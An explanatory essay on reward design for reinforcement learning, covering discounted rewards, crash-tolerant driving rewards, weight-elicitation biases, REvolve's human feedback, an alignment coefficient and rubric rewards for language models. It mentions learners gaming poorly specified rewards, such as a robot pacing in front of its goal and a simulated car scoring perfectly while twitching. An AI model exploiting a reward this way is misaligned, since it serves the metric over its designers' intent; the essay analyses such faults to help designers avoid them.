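Suppose the robot starts four cells away and has 20 steps. The direct route earns 4 points. If it steps back eight times on the way, it makes 12 moves towards the goal, arrives on the last step and earns 12 points.

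| Reward for each step | Direct route, 4 steps | Dawdling route, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| +1 towards the goal, 0 otherwise | 4 | 12 |
| +1 towards the goal, −1 away from it | 4 | 4 |
| −1 for every step | −4 | −20 |

A bonus for arriving doesn't fix the first scheme, because the dawdling robot gets it too. Penalising moves away from the goal stops dawdling from earning extra reward, but doesn't make faster routes score higher. Only the last scheme, which doesn't depend on the direction of the goal, ranks the routes correctly.

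Now add a discount factor $\gamma$ to the first scheme. A robot next to the goal can enter at once for 1 point. It can also step back, return and then enter, which is worth $\gamma + \gamma^2$. Stepping back pays whenever

$$\gamma + \gamma^2 > 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \gamma > 0.618.$$

Under the same reward scheme, the robot walks straight to the goal when the discount factor is 0.5 but paces up and down in front of the goal when it is 0.99.

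Knox recommends choosing rewards whose total has a plain meaning. If each step earns −1, the total is the negative of the travel time. If winning a game earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the expected total is the probability of winning. Designers can judge such totals directly, whereas few people have an opinion on whether a drive deserves 340 points or 410.

### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

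Published reward functions have the same problem. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them closely, mostly with help from the people who wrote them. One of their eight sanity checks compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the crashing car the higher total reward.

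Knox illustrates why weights are hard to set with a car that earns 1 point for each of four steps of progress and then loses 1 for crashing. It ends with 3 points, while a car that stays parked gets none. A larger penalty only means that the car has to make more progress before its points outweigh a crash. For example, a reward function that Min and colleagues published in 2019 deducts 10 points for a collision but adds up to 1 point per step for speed, so ten steps at 80 km/h offset a collision.

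Even a function that ranks the two drives correctly may tolerate too much risk. Suppose a car gets 10 points for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. The penalty looks severe, but driving is worth more than parking as long as

$$10(1-q) - 50q > 0,$$

where $q$ is the chance of a crash. That holds for any $q$ below one in six. Knox and his colleagues made this calculation for published reward functions and converted the results to kilometres per collision, so that they could set them beside the records of human drivers, including drunk teenagers. It is a good way to check a weight, because people have a much clearer idea of an acceptable accident rate than of an acceptable penalty.

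### What decision analysts learned about weights

Decision analysis, the study of choices with several competing aims, asked people for weights long before anyone used them to train robots. Its usual model also multiplies each attribute's score by a weight and adds the results. Two errors that its researchers measured also apply to reward functions.

One difficulty is that when an attribute is scored from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, its weight has to reflect how far apart those options are. Suppose a person compares drives that last 20 to 30 minutes and contain 0 to 10 jolts, and gives time and smoothness 50 points each. One minute then counts as much as one jolt. If the next drives last 20 to 50 minutes and still contain 0 to 10 jolts, the range of times has tripled, so the person should give time 75 points and smoothness 25 to keep the same trade-off.

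| Weights for time and smoothness | Minutes traded for one jolt |
|---|---|
| 75 and 25 (full adjustment) | 1 |
| 60 and 40 (partial adjustment) | 2 |
| 50 and 50 (no adjustment) | 3 |

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjust their weights too little when an attribute's range changes. People seem to answer a general question about how important time is, but that question has no fixed answer unless the amount of time is specified. Decision analysts therefore ask people to compare specific changes, called swings, such as cutting a drive from 50 minutes to 20 or cutting the number of jolts from ten to none.

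A weight in a reward function also can't be judged without knowing the units of the quantity it multiplies. Knox's slides reproduce a reward function for the driving simulator CARLA that multiplies collision damage by −0.000002 and give the range of damage as 0 to 1. On those figures, wrecking the car would lower the reward by only two millionths of a point. If the damage reading actually ran into the millions, the weight would be sensible.

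The other error comes from dividing an attribute into parts. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) found in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* that people give an attribute more weight in total when they see it broken down. In an extreme case, a person weights every item on a list equally. If the list is safety, speed and comfort, comfort gets a third of the weight. If the list replaces comfort with steering, braking and cornering, those three together get 60% and safety drops to 20%.

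Splitting one attribute into several can reverse a decision. Suppose car A scores 0.9 for safety, 0.8 for speed and 0.3 for comfort, while car B scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7. If the three attributes have equal weights, A wins by 0.67 to 0.63. If comfort is split into three attributes with the same scores, making five equally weighted attributes, B wins by 0.66 to 0.52. An engineer who adds a second and third term for jerky driving may increase its total weight in the same way without noticing, and Knox lists redundant attributes among the faults to look for in a reward function. A simple check is to add up the weights by theme before looking at them one by one.

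### When exact weights matter little

People may not need to worry too much about getting weights exactly right. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) looked at predictions such as how well graduate students would do. Putting a few relevant measurements on a common scale and adding them up with equal weights predicted better than experts' overall judgement, and often about as well as using weights fitted to data.

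Simple arithmetic makes this less surprising. If four attributes vary equally and independently, and their true weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, totals calculated with equal weights have a correlation of 0.91 with the true totals. This rises to 0.98 if each pair of attributes has a correlation of 0.5. Equal weights also did well in Hazra and colleagues' search, which fits this pattern.

Dawes's argument depends on conditions that may not hold in training. He assumed that people know whether a higher or lower value of each variable is better, but the participants in Hungry Thirsty got this wrong when they gave a positive reward for standing hungry beside the water. The attributes also must not conflict too strongly. For example, if two attributes have true weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and a correlation of −0.9, the equal-weight totals correlate with the true totals at only 0.50.

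Attributes such as speed and comfort are likely to conflict late in training. Early on, a policy that drives badly is likely to be both slow and jerky. Once every candidate is close to the limit of what the car can do, going faster makes the ride less comfortable, and the weights determine how much comfort to give up for speed. Equal weights are therefore reasonable for a first round or for weeding out poor policies, but less useful for choosing among good ones. They also have the splitting problem, because what counts as "equal" depends on how many items the list contains.

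### The term nobody wrote

Adjusting the weights won't help if the formula lacks a necessary term. The fitness function for the simulated car gave the twitching car a perfect score, and it would not penalize a car for passing a cyclist with 40 cm to spare, though a passenger would notice either fault at once.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a face among thousands without being able to explain how. Much of what they know about driving is similarly hard to put into words, and they think of it only when something violates it. Even a careful expert who is asked in an interview what makes good driving will therefore probably give an incomplete list.

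Poorly set weights and missing terms need different remedies. Better questions can help a person improve a weight, because they already have the attribute in mind. To find a missing term, somebody has to watch behaviour, preferably behaviour that scores well, and ask what is wrong with it.

### Non-experts with simple tasks

Some evidence is less discouraging. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed people without AI expertise a video of a robot's behaviour and asked them to write both a goal and a reward that would produce it. A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at its destination". A reward was a table of scores for taking certain actions while certain facts held. A separate group received a goal or a reward and picked the matching video from three.

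| | Goals correct | Rewards correct |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying, main study (15 people, three tasks) | 18% | 47% |
| Specifying, with videos that highlighted facts becoming false (5 people, three tasks) | 73% | 67% |
| Specifying, with scores for facts alone (15 people, one task) | 67% | 67% |
| Predicting behaviour (15 people, three tasks) | 93% | 91% |

Rani and colleagues expected goals to be easier. Goals did poorly in the main study mostly because some people listed facts that were true during the task but not at the end, such as the robot holding the suitcase. Once the videos showed those facts becoming false, the two methods did about equally well.

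Participants preferred specifying goals to specifying rewards, which took more effort for equal accuracy. On workload scales from 0 to 20, specifying a goal averaged 9.4 and specifying a reward 12.7. Rewards also took 81% longer to specify, and 87% of those who wrote specifications found goals easier.

The tasks were very simple, with six or seven facts and four or five actions each. Nothing happened by chance, and a participant could check every fact in turn. The desired behaviour was on the screen, so participants didn't have to work out their own preferences or trade one aim against another. Scoring was also more lenient for rewards than for goals. A reward table that produced the right behaviour counted as correct even if it allowed other behaviours, while a goal with a missing fact did not. Leaving out the ambiguous tables would lower the 47% to 38%, still well above 18%.

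A reward in this study also had to work in only one situation, whereas Booth and colleagues' had to work for every placement of food and water. This study is good evidence that ordinary people can understand how rewards steer a machine, and that experts' trouble with rewards isn't simply due to an unfamiliar format. It has little bearing on whether ordinary people could balance speed against comfort.

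### One environment at a time

If people can set weights for one situation but struggle to set them for many at once, the task can be split by situation. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let designers write a separate reward for each environment, then had a computer find a common one.

The computer doesn't average the weights. To see why, suppose that in one environment a robot can cross four cells of grass or two of gravel. The designer wants it to take the grass and sets the cost per cell at 1 for grass and 3 for gravel. The routes then cost 4 and 6, so the robot takes the grass. In another environment, the choice is between three cells of gravel and one of water. The designer wants the robot to take the gravel and sets the cost per cell at 1 for gravel and 5 for water. The routes then cost 3 and 5, so the robot takes the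 gravel.

Averaging the two gravel penalties gives 2, even though the designer's numbers were on different scales. The grass and gravel routes then tie at 4 in the first environment. In the second, the robot goes through the water because that route totals 5 and the alternative totals 6.

Ratner and colleagues treat each reward as evidence about behaviour instead. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward $\tilde\theta$ for environment $M$ if the route it produces scores well under the true reward $\theta$:

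$$P(\tilde\theta \mid \theta, M) \propto e^{\beta R(\xi;\,\theta)}$$

Here $\xi$ is the route, $R$ is its total under the true reward, and $\beta$ measures the designer's reliability. Multiplying these probabilities over all environments shows which rewards could plausibly apply to all of them. Penalties of 1, 2.5 and 8 for grass, gravel and water reproduce both the designer's choices. If $\beta$ is 1 and each environment offers only the two routes, with equally many settings leading to each, those penalties are 3.4 times as probable as the averaged ones. The robot then plans with the mean of the plausible rewards.

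In one user study, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set reward weights for five grid environments, either one at a time or all together. Another study used a robot arm that had to move around a person and fragile objects. Across both studies, designing a reward for each environment separately took 51% less time on average, and participants rated it 85% higher for ease of use. In new environments, plans based on the resulting rewards fell short of the best possible plan by 70% less.

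Participants in the grid study saw the route they were meant to produce, so they too did not have to decide what they wanted. Everyone also designed separately first and jointly second. Ratner and colleagues think this order may have put separate design at a slight disadvantage, since people learn with practice, but tiredness could have had the opposite effect.

In further experiments, the method's advantage over joint design was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. Otherwise, the two were about level. A team that tunes a car's reward on a motorway, in a car park and at a crossing would probably benefit from the method, but would have little reason to use it if every test road had every difficulty. Neither approach would reveal a missing term for wet roads if all the environments were dry.

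### Checking a reward against a ranking

Another aid leaves the weights to the engineer but shows how well they agree with somebody's preferences. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call their measure the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in a rollout. A person ranks several of them, the computer ranks the same ones by total reward, and the coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

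$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

Their example is the car that gets 10 points for arriving, 0 for parking and −50 for crashing. A fourth option is a gamble in which the car arrives nine times in ten and crashes once. The gamble is worth 4 points on average, so the reward function ranks it above parking, while a sensible person would rank it below. The reward function and the person agree on five of the six pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The crash penalty would have to exceed 90 points for them to agree on the remaining pair. This check requires no training run, so an engineer can test new weights in seconds.

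Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two ready-made reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. They could all see an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. They picked the function that trained the better policy 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when a chart of the two rankings was added. Mean workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.19 without the coefficient, 1.96 with it, and 1.83 with the added chart.

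Participants were also faster with the coefficient, taking about 6 minutes instead of 11, but the difference was not statistically significant, and these times exclude the work of producing the ranking. Sorting 12 clips takes around 30 comparisons. At a minute per pair, as with the driving videos in REvolve, an expert would spend half an hour to save an engineer five minutes. The reasons to use the coefficient are therefore better choices and less strain. The ranking in this study also contained no human error, because the researchers had generated it from the task's own score.

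Setting weights from scratch is much harder than choosing between two finished functions. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this harder task next in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Eleven practitioners with advanced degrees tuned eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander that has to touch down on a pad. One of the researchers, acting as the expert, had judged 148 pairs of clips. All 11 practitioners could see 15 of those pairs with each clip's total reward, and six also saw the alignment coefficient after every change.

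Craft trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% in the group without it. Overall workload was 30% lower with the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues report both differences as significant, but the groups were tiny. The group without the coefficient had five people, and its mean score of 0.20 had a standard error of 0.20. Since scores must lie between 0 and 1, this means one person's weights worked nearly every time and the other four people's hardly ever did. One or two different participants could have changed the result considerably.

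Setting the weights still took many adjustments, an average of 44 with the coefficient and 50 without it. The lander's standard reward function uses the same eight terms and succeeded every time, so good weights existed, but most participants did not find them. The study assumed that no term was missing. On a real task, a coefficient that stays low whatever weights the engineer tries may mean that a term is missing or that the expert's rankings contradict each other.

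Muslimani and colleagues then had a computer, instead of an engineer, fit the eight weights to the 148 comparisons. With the usual Bradley–Terry penalty, the lander succeeded 50% of the time. With a new penalty based on the coefficient, it succeeded 70% of the time, about as often as with weights set by people who had the coefficient to guide them. The difference between the two penalties was not significant here, but it was in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the computer had to learn from lap times how much to reward progress along the track. The usual penalty produced a weight of 0.5 and the new one 7.0, because comparisons that the model could not fit held the weight down much more under the usual penalty. Cars trained with the larger weight were 7 seconds a lap faster.

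## Ticking a fixed list of attributes alongside a comparison

The practitioners who tuned the lunar lander had to express an expert's preferences as eight numbers. In REvolve, people express their preferences by making comparisons and ticking attributes, and GPT-4 works from those answers, so they don't have to write any numbers. Someone still has to choose the list of attributes and check what GPT-4 produced from the answers.

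### One round of REvolve

REvolve keeps a collection of reward functions and improves it over several generations. For each task, Hazra and colleagues ran seven generations of 16 functions. A generation goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions. In the first generation it works from the task description. Later it edits functions from the collection, with highly rated ones more likely to be its starting point. Half the time it changes one term of a function (mutation), and half the time it merges terms from two functions (crossover).
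2. The computer trains a policy on each function.
3. Ten evaluators judge 20 pairs of clips each. They choose the better clip or declare a tie, and tick the aspects they found satisfactory or in need of improvement.
4. The program converts the choices into Elo ratings.
5. A new function joins the collection if its rating at least matches the average of its group. The collection has 13 such groups, which exchange members only now and then, so that one early success can't crowd out every other idea.
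6. When the program picks a function for editing, GPT-4 receives the ticks in sentence form, the function's rating, and the highest, mean and lowest values that each term reached at intervals during training.

The comparisons therefore determine which functions survive, while the ticks influence what GPT-4 changes in them. Ticks seem particularly suited to crossover. If evaluators liked one car's steering and another's lane keeping, GPT-4 can take the matching term from each function. In the driving task, a search that used only crossover did better than one that used only mutation, and using both worked best. But all three searches used ticks, so the result doesn't show how much the ticks contributed.

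### Two Elo updates

Every policy starts with a rating of 1500. Before a comparison between A and B, the Elo formula gives A an expected score $E_A$ between 0 and 1. The rating $R_A$ then moves according to the actual score $S_A$, which is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss:

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},\qquad R_A^{\text{new}}=R_A+32\,(S_A-E_A)$$

Suppose A beats B in their first comparison. Both had 1500 points, so the expected score was 0.5 and the change is 32 × 0.5 = 16. A now has 1516 points and B has 1484.

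Suppose another evaluator then prefers B. B was slightly less likely to win, with an expected score of 0.454, so it gains 32 × 0.546 = 17.5 points and ends at 1501.5, while A falls to 1498.5. Each has won once, but B is three points ahead because its win came later. A tie in the second comparison would have moved only 1.5 points from A to B.

Hazra and colleagues also compare policies across generations and update all the ratings at the end of each generation, so old comparisons remain useful. They prefer this to marks out of ten because evaluators would have to adjust their scale as the policies improved. The ticks have the same weakness, because steering that looks satisfactory next to the first generation's crashes may look poor by the sixth, yet the template uses the same wording in both generations. Evaluators could instead say which of the two cars steered better, or watch the same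 reference clip in every round.

### From a tick to a changed line of code

When the evaluators marked only smooth steering as poor, GPT-4 concluded that the smoothness term was not sensitive enough or had the wrong scale, and squared the steering deviation. With $\sigma$ for that deviation and $\tau$ for an adjustable multiplier, the bonus for smooth driving went from

$$e^{-\tau\,(\sigma/0.1)}\quad\text{to}\quad e^{-\tau\,(\sigma/0.1)^2}.$$

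The simulated car steers in steps of 2°, or 0.05 on the simulator's scale. If $\tau$ is 1, its value in another of the published functions, the change has these effects on a car that keeps alternating between left and right:

| Steering alternates between | $\sigma$ | Old bonus | New bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° left and right | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 4° left and right | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 8° left and right | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
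| 16° left and right | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

GPT-4 predicted that the squaring would give the learner a sharper gradient, meaning a clearer gain from each improvement. This is true in the middle of the table, where reducing a car's swings from 8° to 4° now adds 0.35 to the bonus instead of 0.23. But the squaring weakens the incentive to improve the car with the largest swings, because reducing them from 16° to 12° now adds about 0.0001 instead of 0.03.

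The edit also raises the bonus for a constant twitch of 2°. If that twitch was what annoyed the evaluators, GPT-4 made the problem worse. A tick beside "smooth steering" doesn't show whether the swings were small and constant or large and rare, so GPT-4 had to guess. Hazra and colleagues publish the edit as an illustration and give no ratings for the car before and after it.

### What the human judgements added

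In REvolve Auto, the hand-written fitness function replaces the comparisons, and GPT-4 gets the training statistics without any ticks. Hazra and colleagues also ran Eureka both with human judgements and without. The percentages below convert the gaps in the final Elo ratings into how often the policy from the human version should win a direct comparison:

| Task | REvolve: human, automatic | Expected wins | Eureka: human, automatic | Expected wins |
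|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1575, 1529 | 57% | 1499, 1411 | 62% |
| Humanoid | 1586, 1514 | 60% | 1557, 1434 | 67% |
| Robotic hand | 1594, 1524 | 60% | 1522, 1443 | 61% |

These advantages are modest. An evaluator would prefer REvolve's policy to REvolve Auto's in about six out of ten pairs. In driving, REvolve came within 11 points of the human driver, which corresponds to winning 48% of the time.

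Chance could explain any one of the REvolve gaps. If a policy is exactly as good as its opponents and their ratings all stay at 1500, its own rating still drifts, with a standard deviation of about 50 points after 25 comparisons without ties. Hazra and colleagues don't state how many comparisons went into the final ratings. The human version won all six contests in the table, which makes chance a less plausible explanation, but the contests are not independent experiments. The ratings within each task depend on one another, and each method was represented by its best policy from only two random seeds (repetitions of the search with different random numbers).

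REvolve also scored higher than REvolve Auto on the measures that REvolve Auto used to select its functions. Its best driving reward reached a fitness of 0.84 against 0.81. Its humanoid averaged 5.67 m/s against 4.71, and its hand scored 0.81 against 0.64, which corresponds to opening the door in about 183 steps instead of 302. If human judgement had only changed which functions survived, REvolve Auto would be expected to score higher on its own measures. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the automatic feedback for the humanoid and the hand was too sparse, because it was just a speed or a number of steps. The ticks may well have helped GPT-4 find better edits, although with two seeds the difference could also have been luck.

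The experiment can't separate the effects of selection and feedback, because the two versions differ in both. A team could separate them by keeping the human comparisons but withholding the ticks from GPT-4, or by giving GPT-4 the ticks but letting the formula select. Hazra and colleagues ran neither variant. They also did not try comments in the evaluators' own words, and they leave more open-ended feedback to future work.

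It is also unknown how tiring the form was. Hazra and colleagues promise "minimal human involvement" in their conference slides, but neither the slides nor the paper gives response times or workload scores. The whole search took 1,400 comparisons per task. Clips lasted 30 to 40 seconds, so each evaluator needed at least 20 to 27 minutes per generation just to watch the 20 pairs.

### Reading the code afterwards

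On their project page, Hazra and colleagues argue that people can inspect the finished reward functions and adjust them to meet safety standards, because every term is readable code. This is an advantage over a neural reward model, but whoever inspects the functions must be able to program. The best functions in the paper show why inspection is necessary.

The best driving function, as printed, adds three terms. Let $v$ be the speed, $d$ the distance from the nearest waypoint and $\sigma$ the steering deviation. Then

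$$r=\frac{2}{1+e^{-2x}}+e^{-10d}+0.5\,e^{-10\sigma},\qquad x=\begin{cases}1-\dfrac{|v-9.75|}{1.75} & 9.0\le v\le 10.5\\[4pt]-1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A collision replaces this sum with −100, and a speed below 4.5 m/s replaces it with −10. The last line clips the result to between −1 and 1.

The speed term is sensible by itself. It pays 1.76 at the ideal speed, 1.52 at the edges of the target range and 0.24 outside it. But since it never falls below 1.52 within the range and the other terms can't be negative, the sum there always exceeds 1 and the last line cuts it to 1:

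| Speed | Lane position and steering | Sum | Reward after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 m/s | centred, steady | 3.19 | 1 |
| 9.5 m/s | 0.3 m off, swinging by 16° | 1.75 | 1 |
| 8.9 m/s | centred, steady | 1.74 | 1 |
| 8.9 m/s | 0.3 m off, swinging by 16° | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Because of clipping, the printed function ignores lane position and smoothness when the car drives at its intended speed. Editing the smoothness term would change nothing at that speed, however often evaluators marked the steering as poor. Clipping also turns the penalties of 100 for a crash and 10 for driving too slowly into the same −1, so a crash is worse for the learner mainly because it ends the drive and forfeits later rewards. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it suggests normalising rewards to a range such as −1 to 1. Dividing the sum by 3.3 would have kept it below 1 while letting every term affect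 the reward. The code that trained the car may differ from the printed version.

The best function from REvolve Auto, as printed, has a similar fault. A clear road for 20 m ahead adds a full point by itself, so a car on an empty road gets the maximum reward after clipping at any speed from 4.5 m/s up.

The other two winning functions contain terms that do the opposite of what their names suggest. For the humanoid, GPT-4 wrote a penalty for "variance in orientation" to encourage stability. Stability concerns how the orientation changes over time, but the printed line calculates the spread among the four numbers that describe it at a single moment. The penalty is 0.009 for a robot standing upright and facing forward, and zero for one particular position with its torso horizontal. For the robotic hand, the "distance cost" is 1 when the palm is on the door handle and 0.95 when it is half a metre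 away, so the term penalises the hand slightly more when it is in the right place.

Neither fault does much harm, because other rewards outweigh it. Running at 5.67 m/s earns the humanoid 0.76 per step, and opening the door earns the hand a bonus of 100. An evaluator therefore could not spot these faults by watching. The hand opens the door, the evaluator ticks the boxes for success, and the wrong sign stays in the next generation of reward functions. The error could matter if someone later reduced the bonus or reused the term in another function.

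A reviewer can find such errors without training anything by inventing a few situations that differ in one respect, calculating the reward for each, and checking whether the better situation scores higher. The table above uses four situations. Repeating this for every attribute on the checklist also shows whether a tick can have any effect.

### Building the list

The best way to choose the attributes is to watch how policies behave. If a designer watches a dozen clips from weak and strong policies with a colleague and writes down every complaint, many of the complaints will usually describe the same few faults. A list based on the reward code tends to repeat what the code already measures.

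Each item should then pass some simple tests:

- *An evaluator can see it in the clip.* "Smooth steering" passes, while "good judgement" leaves people to invent their own meaning.
- *It covers one thing.* "Intersection and turn handling" in REvolve's example covers two, and a car may take bends well but stop in the middle of crossings.
- *The code can respond to it.* None of GPT-4's variables showed whether the car was at an intersection. After a bad mark for intersections, it could only change something related and hope.
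- *Evaluators use both answers.* If nearly every clip gets the same mark, the item costs reading time and provides almost no information.

The form also needs a "not seen" option. Without one, an empty box for intersections could mean that the evaluator saw none, overlooked one or had no opinion. The option removes most of this ambiguity and takes one extra click.

In a small trial, two people can mark the same 20 clips, and the designer can compare their agreement on each item with the agreement expected by chance. If both people mark an item as good nine times in ten, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so agreement of 85% is only (85 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 17%, of the possible improvement over chance. If chance agreement is 50%, the same 85% is 70% of the possible improvement. Where agreement is poor, example clips of good and bad behaviour often help more than a longer definition.

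With ten evaluators, the designer also has to decide how to combine conflicting ticks. Hazra and colleagues describe a template but give no rule for handling disagreement. If six people mark the steering as poor and four as good, a sentence that just calls it poor leaves out the disagreement, which GPT-4 could use. The sentence could give the counts instead, with no extra effort from anyone.

### Faults that ticks can't express

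If the list has no item for cutting corners, an evaluator who notices this fault must either leave it out or tick a related item, such as lane keeping. The substitute tick is worse because it looks like ordinary data and leads the reward engineer to adjust the wrong term.

A tick also doesn't record how bad a fault is, as the steering edit showed. Three levels ("fine", "slightly off", "bad") would help a little, but evaluators would hesitate more over each box. The levels would also not record *when* the fault occurred. In a 40-second clip, poor steering may mean one lurch at a bend or a twitch all the way through, and the two need different code. If evaluators can press a key when they notice the fault, the program can record the time and look up the speed and steering at that point.

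Missing information about trade-offs is harder to repair. Suppose an evaluator marks speed as good and steering as poor. The ticks are the same whether or not they would accept a slower car in return for a calmer one. The comparison can supply some of this information if it pairs a fast, jerky car with a slow, smooth one. Teams that care about a particular trade-off should therefore choose some pairs deliberately instead of selecting them all at random.

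### Habit, halo effects and fatigue

Ticking boxes is quick, so evaluators can easily do it without thinking. An evaluator who ticks the same boxes for 18 of 20 clips may have seen 18 similar drives, but comparing the ticks with the logs usually shows whether this is so. If the collision flag was on in five of those 18 clips and the evaluator praised collision avoidance in all of them, the ticks are unreliable.

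A subtler problem is the halo effect, in which the evaluator's overall impression affects their marks for every attribute. A car that crashes, for example, also gets bad marks for steering and speed. Asking evaluators for the ticks right after they choose a winner probably encourages this, because people like their reasons to support their decision. In a simulator, the designer can check for it by comparing the steering ticks with the measured steering deviation. If the ticks match crashes more closely than steering deviation, the evaluators are marking their general impression. Having half of them tick before they choose will show whether the order matters.

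Fatigue has been studied for longer in interactive evolutionary computation, where a person's judgements replace the fitness function in an evolutionary search, for example for images, sounds or designs. Takagi (2001) surveyed this field in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* and identified human fatigue as its main remaining problem. A computer can evaluate thousands of candidates over hundreds of generations, but a person tires after ten or twenty generations of a few candidates each. Sounds and videos are harder to judge than pictures because the person can't compare them at a glance and has to remember earlier ones. One remedy in the survey is a coarser rating scale, which spares people from weighing small differences and makes the search only slightly less precise.

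REvolve avoids part of this problem. Evaluators only choose between two clips, and in the driving task each generation trains for 50 hours, which gives them two days to recover. They can still tire within a session, and the judgements get harder towards the end, when the policies resemble each other. Progress levelled off by the fifth generation, so the last two added 400 comparisons per task for little visible benefit. A rising share of ties is a useful sign that progress has levelled off, provided the designer repeats a few easy pairs to rule out tiredness as the cause.

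### Fixed attributes for language models

Checklists for written answers are similar, but evaluators usually give scores instead of ticks. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) published about 10,000 pairs of answers from language models. At least three evaluators scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The list is the same for every question, unlike a rubric, which sets criteria for each one.

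Scores record how strongly a response shows each attribute, but someone must again choose weights to combine the five scores into the single number that training maximises. For verbosity and complexity, the engineer who sets the weight must also decide whether it should be positive or negative. A long answer may be thorough or padded, and an evaluator can score its length without deciding which it is.

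HelpSteer2 added comparisons to existing scores, rather than ticks to a comparison. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had evaluators compare the answers in each pair and justify their choice in writing. A reward model trained on both the scores and the comparisons reached 94.1% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers, and ranked first among more than 140 models in October 2024. That ranking is long out of date, but the result supports the idea behind REvolve's form, that an overall choice and a separate score can complement each other.

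Neither scores nor comparisons show where an answer goes wrong. In an earlier experiment, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), evaluators marked errors in the text and assigned each to a category, such as irrelevant material, false statements or missing information. A separate reward model learned each category, so training could penalise the faulty sentence instead of the whole answer. Evaluators have to read more closely to find where an error begins and ends, and the engineer still has to decide how heavily to penalise false statements relative to irrelevant ones.

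## Writing the checklist: rubrics for language models

People have to write a new rubric for each question, unlike the fixed lists in REvolve and HelpSteer2. A language model usually then checks the answers against the rubric's criteria. People therefore spend their effort predicting what a good answer would contain rather than reading answers, and this prediction takes more expertise.

People couldn't check answers against rubrics at the scale that training requires. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on about 20,000 medical questions with an average of 7.5 criteria each. The model wrote 16 answers to every question, so checking each answer once against each criterion would take about 2.4 million judgements.

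Rubrics are most useful where no program can check the answer, but they can also supplement a program where one exists. In mathematics, for example, a program can confirm that the final result is correct even when the reasoning is wrong. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that uses them to penalise faulty steps, and reports that combining rewards from a program with rewards from a rubric did better than using either alone.

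### From criteria to a reward

Turning a rubric into a reward takes five steps:

1. An expert reads the question and writes criteria, each of which an answer either meets or doesn't.
2. The expert assigns points to each criterion, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for a fault.
3. The model in training answers the question.
4. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria the answer meets.
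5. A program adds up the points for those criteria and divides by the sum of all the positive points.

If $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}.$$

Suppose somebody asks, "I've had a sore throat for two days. Should I take antibiotics?" A doctor might write four criteria, and three answers might meet them as follows:

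| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that most sore throats are viral and that antibiotics don't act on viruses | +5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Names warning signs that need urgent care, such as trouble breathing | +8 | yes | yes | no |
| Asks about fever and other symptoms | +3 | no | yes | yes |
| Suggests using antibiotics left over from an earlier illness | −6 | no | yes | no |
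| Score | | 13/16 = 0.81 | 10/16 = 0.63 | 8/16 = 0.50 |

An answer that only recommended the leftover antibiotics would score −6/16, or −0.38. The medical benchmark HealthBench (Arora et al., 2025) uses points from −10 to 10. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) notes that single conversations can score below zero there too. HealthBench averages scores over conversations, so a conversation with thirty criteria counts as much as one with five.

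### A fitness function for a single question

Answer B gives bad advice, yet it scores higher than answer C, which is only incomplete. The doctor would have to raise the penalty above 8 points to reverse the order. When choosing −6, the doctor was probably thinking about how bad it is to take leftover antibiotics, without comparing that with how bad it is to leave out the warning signs.

A rubric with points is a small fitness function. Its weights are as hard to set as those of the driving formula, and the writer needs new ones for every question. *GAPS* (2025), which describes a competing medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench for relying on criteria that people wrote and weighted without clearly explaining their priorities.

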